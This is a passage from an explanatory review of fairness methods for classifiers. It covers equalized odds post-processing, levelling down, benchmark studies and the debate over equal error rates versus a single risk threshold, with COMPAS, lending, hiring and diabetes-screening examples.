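Their alternative replaces the flat stretch between a group's two thresholds with a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so that a higher score never lowers a person's chance and usually raises it. They tried four shapes of curve and searched for new thresholds each time to keep the error rates equal. The simplest shape consists of two straight lines. Its formula gives these chances of a loan:

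| Credit score | White, coin flip | White, smoother curve | Black, coin flip | Black, smoother curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% | 97% | 83% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% | 97% | 84% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% | 97% | 100% |

The curves barely reduced accuracy, which stayed at about 82.4 percent for white applicants, and the remaining differences in error rates were below 0.0002. On COMPAS scores, the method again kept accuracy and error rates nearly unchanged. The coin-flip rule had given white men with COMPAS scores from 24 to 41 the same 11.6 percent chance of a high-risk rating, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

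The improvement applies only to comparisons within a group. Small and colleagues assume that people of different races are never similar enough to compare, so their version of individual fairness ignores differences between groups. At a score of 25, the gap between black and white applicants' chances grows from 47 to 64 percentage points.

The curves can also be steep, as when a black applicant's chance climbs from zero to 83 percent in less than four points of credit score. Hispanic applicants, whose ROC curve is the lowest at the chosen point, keep a single cutoff of 30 under every version. Their chance still jumps from zero to 100 percent at that score, with no intermediate values, so the method meets neither of its individual conditions for this group.

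### Levelling down in the hiring example

A smoother lottery changes who in a group loses, but the group can still lose overall. In the hiring example, equalizing the error rates withdraws about 109 offers from group A, most of them from qualified people. Group B gains 50 offers, which the rule distributes at random among the applicants the classifier had rejected, so only about 5 go to qualified people.

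The employer could make the 50 extra offers to B without withdrawing any from A. If the number of jobs is fixed, some offers to A would have to go, but the total also falls from 700 to about 641. Even if each new offer to B replaces one to A, A loses about another 59 offers that nobody in B receives.

The same thing happens in ProPublica's COMPAS counts, where a "yes" is a high-risk rating. The equalized odds rule would newly rate as high risk about 220 white defendants who did not go on to reoffend, without helping black defendants. The calibrated variant shows this even more clearly, because withholding one group's predictions leaves the other group's scores unchanged. This was part of Pleiss and colleagues' own objection to it.

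### The objection to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers should reject levelling down, which they define as a loss for a better-served group that is "not causally linked to improvements" for a worse-served one. Their main example is an imagined lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can start by moving the Black patients the system is least certain about from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. A gap may remain when the false alarms become unacceptable. The hospital can still close it by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

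They trace the problem to what fairness measures don't specify. Equal opportunity requires the groups' true positive rates to match, but not at any particular level. Developers then choose the level that preserves the most accuracy. Changing uncertain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy, whereas raising only the worse-served group's rate means overturning decisions about which the model is more confident.

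In the hiring example, to raise B's TPR to A's 0.8 without changing its decisions about A, the employer would have to accept half of the B applicants it had refused, 40 of them qualified and 360 not. It would then make 680 mistakes in total, compared with 435 under the best equal opportunity rule and 700 if it refused everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons against levelling down:

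- It harms people needlessly where good predictions are valuable in themselves, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and can stigmatize groups.
- It falls short of equality law's aim of improving the position of disadvantaged people, and wastes an opportunity to do so.
- It conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that want everyone to have enough.

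They accept equality measures as a warning that something may be wrong, but they object to using them to choose a model. They prefer to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and raise the rate for any group that falls below it.

To see how common the pattern is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360 on the Adult and German credit data. In each case they report, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Neither example used either post-processing method, and a fall in one group's rate does not by itself prove that the loss was unnecessary. However, toolkits usually reduce the two groups' rates to a single gap, which hides whether either group lost.

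### Replies

One reply is the incentive argument from Hardt and colleagues, repeated by Small and colleagues, that a model's owner can invest in better data, while people in the worst-predicted group cannot. This argument has the same weakness here. If a hospital misses a cancer, the patient bears most of the harm, and the hospital may be unable to buy a better predictor at any price.

A better reply in some settings is that places are scarce. Goethals, Calders and Martens (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy-Fairness*, point out that banks have loan quotas, universities have limited places and health services can screen only so many people. If the decision maker fills every place, any place one group loses goes to another, and the question is how to share them. But standard post-processing does not keep the number of places fixed. When Goethals and colleagues ran AIF360's equalized odds tool on the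 Adult dataset, the share of people predicted to have high incomes fell from 24.7 to 15.1 percent. On their other four datasets, it rose slightly.

The remaining reply is empirical: perhaps worse-off groups usually do gain.

### Is bias mitigation a zero-sum game?

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tabular data (records in rows and columns). Chen also led the benchmark of 17 method settings in the previous section. The new study covered eight methods, including equalized odds post-processing but not the calibrated variant. It used five datasets and four kinds of model, which made 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two, and ran each method 20 times per task. The researchers recorded whether each group's own rates rose or fell by a statistically significant amount, not only the gaps between groups.

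| Share of single-attribute tests | Better-off group: fell | Better-off group: rose | Worse-off group: rose | Worse-off group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all eight methods | 52% | 7% | 64% | 3% |
| TPR, all eight methods | 51% | 7% | 55% | 4% |
| FPR, all eight methods | 46% | 7% | 61% | 3% |
| Selection rate, equalized odds post-processing | 53% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| TPR, equalized odds post-processing | 59% | 3% | 44% | 9% |
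| FPR, equalized odds post-processing | 34% | 6% | 69% | 0% |

The better-off group lost selections in about half of the tests, while the worse-off group gained them in nearly two-thirds. In tasks with two protected attributes, the most favored of the four groups lost selections in 49 percent of tests, and the least favored gained them in 68 percent.

Equalized odds post-processing helped qualified people in the worse-off group less than its effect on selection rates suggests. On average, it raised the group's true positive rate (TPR) by 2.5 percentage points and its false positive rate (FPR) by 5.7. Changing randomly chosen refusals to "yes" would produce this pattern, because the classifier had refused a larger share of unqualified people than of qualified people. In the better-off group, the TPR fell by 4.3 points and the FPR by 1.1.

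Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier findings on images and text. In those studies, methods often lowered performance for every group, or lowered it for the best-off group without helping the worst-off. This is probably because large image models, like Narla's random forests, memorize their training data. The tabular models made errors on about 9 percent of their training data, and the methods changed group rates in the same direction on training and test data.

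Despite the term "zero-sum", the results of the study's own remedy indicate that one group's loss is not what produces the other's gain. Chen and colleagues took MirrorFair, a method that combines the original model with one trained on an altered copy of the data, and applied it only to the worse-off group. That group did as well on all three rates as under the full method in 31 of 32 tasks. The better-off group's selection rate was higher than under the full method in 19 tasks and lower in only one. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable in 28. Most of the better-off group's losses were therefore unnecessary for the other group's gains, which fits Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition of levelling down.

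The remedy leaves a wider demographic parity gap than the full method: the gap was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. It also raises the overall selection rate slightly more, by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, which matters if places are limited. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness measures should take account of each group's absolute results, and that people may resist measures they believe come at their expense.

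Applying the same idea to the hiring example would leave A's decisions unchanged and flip only the 50 decisions in B. Nobody would lose an offer, but the TPR gap would shrink only from 0.2 to 0.175.

### Different people behind similar rates

Two methods can close the same gap by changing the decisions for different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then applied several fairness methods tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, fewer than 9 percent of the people whose prediction was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them. This was true both among methods that target demographic parity and among those that target equalized odds. The latter included Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' method.

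The figure overstates the disagreement. On the credit card data, one demographic parity method changed 0.4 percent of predictions on average and another changed 18.4 percent, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3 percent even if the second method had changed every prediction the first did. The models also sometimes differed in performance. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the three equalized odds methods ranged from 62.9 to 73.7 percent. Still, someone whose application depends on the choice of method has reason to ask why the developer chose that one.

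The clearest contrast is in how two methods reached demographic parity on Adult:

| Share predicted to have a high income | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |

Reject option classification removed two-thirds of the men's positive predictions and left the women's rate unchanged. Learning fair representations, which transforms the data before training, roughly doubled the women's rate. A report giving only the gap between the men's and women's rates would make the two methods look equally good. The first result is also an exception to Chen and colleagues' general pattern, because it is levelling down on tabular data.

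The people whose predictions change can also differ between runs of the same method. Over ten runs on a Dutch census dataset, one training-time method changed an average of 27 percent of predictions, but only 0.01 percent of people had theirs changed in every run. The demographic parity version of Fairlearn's post-processing was much more consistent, changing 18.2 percent of predictions on average and 17.3 percent in every run. Equalized odds usually needs more randomization than demographic parity, so the people it affects are likely to vary more between runs.

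Post-processing also changed predictions for the fewest people overall, because it starts from the original model's predictions. Krco and colleagues see this as an advantage for an organization that has already checked its model and wants to avoid unnecessary changes. But a good average result can miss a subgroup. For most demographic parity methods, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates in the Adult dataset was above 0.9 for the whole population but below 0.5 among people under 26.

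### The order within each group

A decision maker might accept a method that changes many decisions if it still selects the strongest candidates in each group. Goethals and colleagues checked whether methods do this by comparing how models ranked people before and after mitigation. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

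Methods that change the data or the training reordered people, sometimes drastically. On Adult, learning fair representations gave values of 0.002 for women and 0.034 for men, so the new order within each sex was almost unrelated to the old one. Within each sex, its scores also distinguished high earners from others about as well as chance. Other methods changed the order less and occasionally improved it.

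All three post-processing methods in the study scored exactly 1 because they don't change the model's scores. This is misleading for equalized odds post-processing on labels, because the ranking by score stays the same but the final decisions may not follow it. AIF360's tool flips randomly chosen labels within a group, so an accepted applicant with a score of 0.95 can be rejected while one with 0.55 stays accepted.

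Goethals and colleagues recommend building the most accurate ranking for each group and then selecting from the top of each, with the number of places fixed in advance. This works directly for demographic parity, where a university can admit the top 10 percent of each group. Equalized odds is harder because selecting from the top sets a single threshold per group, which rarely satisfies it. The researchers acknowledge that other fairness measures may need a further optimization step. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that the law allows different treatment by group.

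### Searching for the people who were harmed

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, tried to identify the kinds of people whom mitigation harms. They tested seven methods, including both of the post-processing methods discussed here, on Adult, bank marketing data and an artificial recruitment dataset. They then trained a decision tree, a model made of simple if-then rules, to describe those who received an unfavorable decision. They reported these shares of people as negatively affected:

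| Dataset | Equalized odds post-processing | Calibrated variant |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Adult | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Bank marketing | 8.1% | 7.8% |

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues attribute these unfavorable outcomes solely to mitigation, but their method cannot support that because they compared the final predictions with the true outcomes instead of with the original model's predictions. The table therefore includes every false negative, even those the original model would have made. On the bank data, both methods matched the original model's 90 percent accuracy, yet about 8 percent of people still counted as harmed. On Adult, accuracy fell from 84.3 to 79.5 percent under each method, so mitigation did add mistakes, but the study does not show how many were new refusals.

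The descriptions of the affected people are also weak. For the calibrated variant on Adult, one of the decision tree's rules picked out unmarried people under 44 from Poland or France who worked long hours and had limited capital gains. The paper reports the tree's precision for negatively affected people as 17.8 percent. Its other results are consistent with that figure only if it is recall, the share of negatively affected people the tree found, which means the tree missed more than four out of five of them.

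Comparing decisions before and after mitigation, as Krco and colleagues did, would be a better test. But for equalized odds post-processing on labels, a search for detailed profiles should find little, because the method uses only a person's group and original decision and otherwise picks at random whose decision changes. In the hiring example, the people who lose offers are picked at random from the accepted applicants in A, so their files should not differ, on average, from the files of those who keep their offers.

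## Whether another method can avoid the trade-off

Withdrawing offers at random is a crude way to equalize error rates, but a subtler method would not avoid the side effects on selection rates and predictive values. As earlier sections showed, both depend only on a group's TPR, FPR and base rate, whether the developer adjusted the data, the training or the outputs. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* expresses seven common fairness criteria in terms of these three numbers.

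A better method can still give both groups a better shared TPR and FPR. Suppose a new training method gave both groups in the hiring example a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, instead of 0.625 and 0.156. The PPV gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.22, but the gap in selection rates would grow from 0.14 to 0.21.

The choice of method therefore matters mainly for accuracy and for which members of each group get a "yes". Researchers have disagreed about how much accuracy post-processing loses unnecessarily, and two of its three inventors later worked on opposite sides of the question.

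### Cases where post-processing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proved that post-processing can be far from the best solution. Nathan Srebro co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the original method. In one version of the paper's example, half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 95 percent of the time, and another input, such as a test result, matches it 90 percent of the time.

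A developer who trains for accuracy and keeps only the labels gets a classifier that ignores the test and gives a "yes" to everyone in one group and a "no" to everyone in the other. Post-processing can use only the label and the group, which carry the same information, so it can equalize the error rates only by treating everybody alike. Half of its decisions are then wrong. A classifier that used the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong about only 10 percent of people.

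Probability scores would have prevented this failure. In the same example, the true probability of a positive outcome is about 0.99 or 0.68 in one group, depending on the test result, and about 0.32 or 0.01 in the other. A separate threshold for each group, set between its two values, recovers the test result exactly. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing the best possible score gives the best equalized odds predictor.

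Scores don't help if the model that produced them was too simple. Suppose the model can use only one of the two inputs, and it uses group membership. Its scores then contain no information about the test, so post-processing again gives everyone the same answer, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Another model that uses only one input is fair and has an error of at most 0.09.

Woodworth and colleagues concluded that developers need to consider fairness during training, but their own procedure still ends with post-processing. It trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to fit a randomized correction for the remaining gap. They also proved that finding the best classifier under such a constraint is computationally hard in general, and proposed a weaker condition that makes the problem manageable for linear models.

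The examples are extreme because in them group membership predicts the outcome better than any other recorded feature. Whether this is true of real data has to be tested.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared post-processing with other fairness methods on a large scale. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing for two reasons. Researchers usually required it to remove the whole gap in error rates, while competing methods left part of the gap and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a different model, so an apparent advantage could come from better predictions alone.

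To deal with the unequal targets, they wrote a linear program that post-processes scores so that no two groups' TPRs or FPRs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Each group gets its own point under its ROC curve. A small tolerance can also remove the need for coin tosses, as 0.05 did in one of their examples.

Unprocessing corrects for differences between the starting models. It takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and sets a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy, with no fairness constraint. The result shows how accurate the underlying scores are.

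Suppose an employer's own model is 80 percent accurate with an equalized odds gap of 0.20, and a vendor's fairness-trained model is 78 percent accurate with a gap of 0.05. If unprocessing raises the vendor's accuracy only to 79 percent, the employer's model probably has the better scores. Post-processing the employer's scores to a gap of 0.05 should then give at least 78 percent accuracy. This isn't guaranteed, because in Woodworth and colleagues' example the most accurate classifier is the worst one to post-process.

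Cruz and Hardt tested the prediction with 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five tasks from US census survey data, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. They used four standard learning methods, alone and combined with five fairness methods, which gave 20 kinds of model. They trained each kind 50 times with different settings. Other experiments used only the two largest racial groups, or data from a medical survey.

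For each task, Cruz and Hardt chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and post-processed it to a range of tolerances. At every size of gap, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others, within 95 percent confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt think that modern methods such as gradient boosting, which produced the best model on all five census tasks, come close to the true probabilities on tabular data, and that this is why Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not arise.

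Fairness-aware training can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since some of these methods take about ten times as long to train. They did not test images or text, and they could include only methods with usable code. A developer with a small dataset, or with only a vendor's yes-or-no labels, is closer to the situation Woodworth and colleagues warned about.

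Given these findings, equalized odds post-processing might have done better in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues if they had tested a version that used scores and allowed the same remaining gap as its competitors. They used AIF360's label-based tool, which aims for exact equality, and it had the best trade-off in only 4 percent of scenarios.

### Work since 2025

Two later papers support the view that when a developer intervenes matters less than it seems. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-time fairness methods into ordinary training and a later correction that uses only the model's predictions and the fairness constraint. The two-step versions performed almost exactly as well as the original methods.

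*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision maker's gain are the same for all three kinds of method. The decision rule that achieves each trade-off applies a threshold for each group to the true probability of a positive outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a training-time method arrived at such thresholds without access to the protected attribute. For some measures, including PPV, the best rule can accept only people below the threshold in one group.

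Their theorem covers measures that compare one rate at a time, such as the selection rate or the TPR. Equalized odds constrains two rates at once and often needs randomization, so the theorem does not settle the question for it. The theorem also describes an ideal limit and does not establish which method comes closest to it with finite data.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes training-time methods as typically giving the best trade-off, because they optimize for accuracy and fairness together. This is a good reason when the model is too simple to use all the relevant information, but a weaker one for flexible models on large tabular datasets, where Cruz and Hardt found no such advantage.

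### Small violations of several measures

The impossibility theorems assume that each measure must be exactly equal across groups. Some methods drop this requirement and look for decisions or scores that leave a small gap in each measure.

Hsu and colleagues sort people into bins by score. For each group, their method calculates the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. After the moves, the following shares may differ between groups by no more than a chosen tolerance in every bin:

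- the share of the group that falls in the bin (demographic parity)
- the share of the group's true positives, and of its true negatives, that falls in the bin (equalized odds)
- the share of people in the bin who have a positive outcome (predictive parity)

The method looks for the solution that meets these limits while changing scores least. It also restricts how far anyone's score can move and requires higher bins to contain a larger share of positive outcomes. The problem is hard to solve because the predictive parity limit compares ratios whose numerators and denominators both depend on the moves. Hsu and colleagues therefore rewrote it as a mixed-integer program, which lets a solver calculate how far a solution might be from the best one. On eight datasets, including COMPAS and six census tasks, that margin averaged between about 2 and 17 percent after ten minutes.

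They also compared their method with the calibrated variant on random forests with test data. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random person with a positive outcome scores higher than a random person with a negative one. Each gap is the largest across all bins.

| | Original model | Calibrated variant | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
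| Equalized odds gap | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.147 | 0.415 | 0.155 |

The integer program roughly halved two of the gaps with almost no loss of AUC, but it did not improve predictive parity. The calibrated variant's large predictive parity gap is surprising for a method designed to preserve calibration. Random forests often produce poorly calibrated scores, as Hsu and colleagues note, so the test may not have met the method's requirement that the input scores be calibrated.

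Small gaps in each bin can also add up. Suppose there are ten bins, and the share of group B's members in each of the top five is 0.01 smaller than group A's. Every bin is within a tolerance of 0.01, but a threshold just below the top five bins selects a share of B's members that is 5 percentage points smaller than A's.

### What four constraints cost

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* works with decisions, so its tolerances apply to the gaps an auditor would measure. The method searches under each group's ROC curve for the TPR and FPR that give the highest accuracy while keeping the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV each within 0.05. Because the PPV limit is again a ratio, the method picks a central value, requires every group's PPV to lie within 0.025 of it, and solves a linear program. It repeats this for a range of central values and keeps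 the best result.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS with two groups and on census income data with five, averaging 50 runs. They compared it with the original neural network and with a recent post-processing method that targets equalized odds alone:

| | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | Negative predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, original | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
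| COMPAS, equalized odds only | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS, four constraints | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Income, original | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Income, equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Income, four constraints | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The rows for equalized odds alone provide evidence missing from most benchmarks. Bringing the error rates closer together lowered accuracy by only one percentage point and more than halved the gap in selection rates. But the PPV gap doubled on COMPAS and grew from 0.23 to 0.33 on the income data.

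Controlling the PPV gap as well lowered accuracy by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 points on the income data, and on COMPAS it only returned the gap to its original size. By ProPublica's counts, rating every black and white defendant low risk would be right about 53 percent of the time, so the four constraints removed nearly half of the model's advantage over that rule.

The extra constraints also moved the disparity to negative predictive values, which the method did not control. This follows from the earlier point that equal error rates and similar PPVs require a TPR many times the FPR when base rates differ. A developer can usually get such a high ratio only by saying "yes" to very few people. If nearly everyone gets a "no", the share of refusals that are wrong in each group approaches that group's base rate, so it differs between groups.

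A better method of adjusting the same scores could not have avoided much of this loss of accuracy. The researchers calculated that post-processing under the four constraints could reach an accuracy of at most 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.69 on the income data, even with the test outcomes known in advance. More accurate scores might reduce the loss.

Hsu and colleagues' method did poorly in this comparison, leaving a selection rate gap of 0.26 and a TPR gap of 0.25 on COMPAS. The researchers attribute this to the method implicitly using each group's median score as the threshold when there are only two bins, a cruder setting than Hsu and colleagues designed it for.

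Another test on the income data required similar TPRs, PPVs and negative predictive values. With a tolerance of 0.05 there was often no solution, so the researchers allowed 0.10. Bell and colleagues were right that a tolerance makes conflicting measures achievable, but in this test accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57 and the gap in selection rates doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

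Reich and Vijaykumar drop a different premise, that the same output must satisfy both criteria. They prove a version of the impossibility result for any single output, whether a score or a decision. Their method calibrates the scores but equalizes error rates only for decisions made at one shared cutoff.

The method first finds the best shared TPR and FPR at which every group's "yes" and "no" decisions are reliable enough for the cutoff. It then moves people between score values, partly at random, to produce those rates. Among the calibrated scores that achieve them, it picks the ones closest to the originals.

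In the hiring example, whether calibrated scores can give equal error rates depends on the cutoff. After post-processing, accepted applicants have a calibrated score of 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, while rejected applicants score 0.31 in A and 0.1 in B. A cutoff of 0.5 for everyone therefore reproduces the decisions and keeps the error rates equal. With a cutoff of 0.6, the PPV in B would have to be at least 0.6, which requires a TPR at least six times the FPR. Equal error rates would require the same ratio in A, but the highest ratio possible there is four, so the only solution is to reject everyone. More informative data would make more cutoffs workable.

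Reich and Vijaykumar also tested the method on a US household survey. They predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities from more than 1,800 answers given two years earlier. Their imagined lender approves only people with a score above about 0.9. In this test they equalized the TPR between more and less educated people and let the FPR vary:

| | Lender's loss | TPR, more / less educated | FPR, more / less educated |
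|---|---|---|---|
| All data, most accurate scores | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 |
| All data, calibrated with equal TPR | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 |
| Sensitive data left out | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 |

Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity rule gave the same error rates and the same loss as the calibrated method, so calibration did not add to the lender's loss. Leaving out sensitive information, a common alternative, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups.

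Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that the method does not remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values. The method also works only if the decision maker relies on the new scores. A lender that could still see the original scores would have a reason to use those instead. If the cutoff is uncertain, the developer can design for a range of cutoffs, but the conditions become stricter and the scores less accurate.

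### Base rates that respond to the stakes

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the premise that base rates are fixed. Its model covers situations in which people choose their behavior with the decision in mind, such as whether to report their taxes honestly. A person who complies receives the favorable decision with a probability equal to the TPR, and one who does not comply receives it with a probability equal to the FPR. People therefore comply if:

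cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

The stakes are the value of a favorable decision compared with an unfavorable one, such as the size of a fine avoided. In the model's solution, randomized post-processing first gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. The institution then sets the stakes for each group so that equal shares comply. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the groups' confusion matrices match, and so do their selection rates and predictive values.

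Suppose TPR minus FPR is 0.5, and the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group A and 1 in group B. People with negative costs would rather comply, so even without any stakes, 50 percent of A and 16 percent of B do. Setting the stakes at 2 for B and 0 for A brings both groups to 50 percent, but the same decision then has consequences only for members of B.

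Equal stakes can equalize the base rates only if the groups' cost distributions cross, which rules out cases where one group's costs are higher throughout. If A's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, stakes of 4 for everyone bring compliance to 84 percent in both groups. But if B's costs center on −1 instead of 1, the distributions cross only at a negative cost. The institution would then have to penalize compliance until just 16 percent of each group complied, which is a form of levelling down.

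Institutions already vary the stakes in some areas, for example by tying fines to income. Varying them by race or sex would raise harder legal and moral questions, which the paper leaves open. The approach also cannot help when the outcome is already fixed, as with a medical diagnosis or a past offense.

The formula implies that equalized odds post-processing could also weaken the incentive to train for a job. In the hiring example, post-processing lowered TPR minus FPR from 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B to 0.47 in both. If applicants weigh the cost of training against their improved chance of an offer, and the value of the job stays the same, fewer people in each group will find training worthwhile.

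## Which measure to target

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no method satisfies every fairness measure, so someone has to choose which to target. Researchers have defended equal error rates, a single risk threshold and equal selection rates. Much of their disagreement is about who should bear the harm from uncertain predictions and how far to trust recorded outcomes.

### The case for equal error rates

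The main argument for equalized odds is the incentive it creates, described earlier. Equalized odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the people affected to the model's owner, who can buy better data.

Hardt and colleagues give a second reason. A model with little information about an individual relies partly on group averages, so the most accurate score can be more strongly correlated with group membership than the outcome is. Adjusting the score or threshold by group compensates for this excess correlation, and they describe the adjustment as a kind of affirmative action.

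In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute the first argument. They used the COMPAS data to estimate each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offense. The estimates were about equally good for black and white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate, because 21 percent of them were rearrested for violence, compared with 12 percent of white defendants. A gap in false positive rates is therefore not evidence that a developer has worse information about one group.

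Corbett-Davies and Goel also showed that worse predictions can close a gap in false positive rates. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger subgroups and gave everyone in a subgroup its average risk. With a detention threshold of 25 percent, the false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

This second result is an argument against equalizing the false positive rate alone. Equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates, and a score that weak would almost certainly identify a smaller share of reoffenders than the white defendants' score at the same false positive rate. The first result is harder to rebut, because equalized odds can require a decision maker to treat equally risky people differently even when the data are equally good for both groups.

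### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. Suppose a wrong "yes" costs F more than a correct "no", and a wrong "no" costs M more than a correct "yes". A person whose chance of the positive outcome is r should then receive a "yes" if:

r ≥ F / (F + M)

With the costs in the earlier lending example, F is 6 and M is 1, which gives the same threshold of 6/7. If F and M are the same for everyone, so is the threshold.

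Equal treatment in this sense usually produces unequal error rates. An error rate counts people far above and far below the threshold as well as those near it, and groups differ in how many people they have in each range. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. In the recruitment example, a threshold of 0.5 on calibrated scores gave a false positive rate of 11 percent for men and 4 percent for women, although the service treated people with the same score alike.

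Error rates can also improve while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 200 of the 500 black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent. Prosecutors then charge another 500 low-risk black people with minor drug offenses. If the court releases all of them and none reoffends, the rate falls to 20 percent.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues later added a medical example to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in a sample of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes affects 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent means testing 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79 and 67 percent. Thresholds of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white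 Americans would bring both selection rates to 75 percent. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a test, and some white Americans would have one they don't need.

In the COMPAS data, if 25 percent is the best detention threshold, equalizing false positive rates requires a threshold of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for black defendants. The court would then detain white defendants whom it should release, and release black defendants whose likely victims mostly live in those defendants' own communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel reverse the two figures, but this must be a slip. A lower threshold for black defendants would raise their false positive rate, which is already higher, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves conclude that the threshold for white defendants would be too strict.

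The expanded paper also proves that this conflict is typical. For almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity or equalizes false positive rates.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that equalizing false positive rates imposes unequal standards without a reason for them, because it requires different thresholds whether or not the groups' interests differ. The paper makes a stronger case for calibration, since miscalibrated scores reliably lead to unjustified differences in treatment, but it does not treat calibration as sufficient for fairness.

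### What a single threshold takes for granted

The argument for one threshold assumes that the scores are close to each person's true risk, which calibration does not guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by zip code. If black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with high default rates, much as in the illegal practice of redlining.

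The same objection applies to the calibrated variant of equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a decision maker can discriminate by replacing individual scores with averages. This pulls a group's scores toward its mean and, depending on where the threshold is, moves many people to the same side of it. The calibrated variant also replaces individual scores with the group's average when it withholds predictions for a random share of a group. The developer's purpose is different, but calibration does not protect the people affected in either case.

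The argument also depends on the assumption that a given mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds. They also accept that a single threshold may be wrong when a decision about one person affects others, for example when students benefit from a diverse class.

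College admissions combine that kind of benefit with a limited number of places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a college with a million applicants and room for a quarter of them, and assumed that it wanted both academic preparation and diversity. The best policies used a separate threshold for each group. Policies that satisfied a causal version of equalized odds, based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted, did worse on both goals than other available policies.

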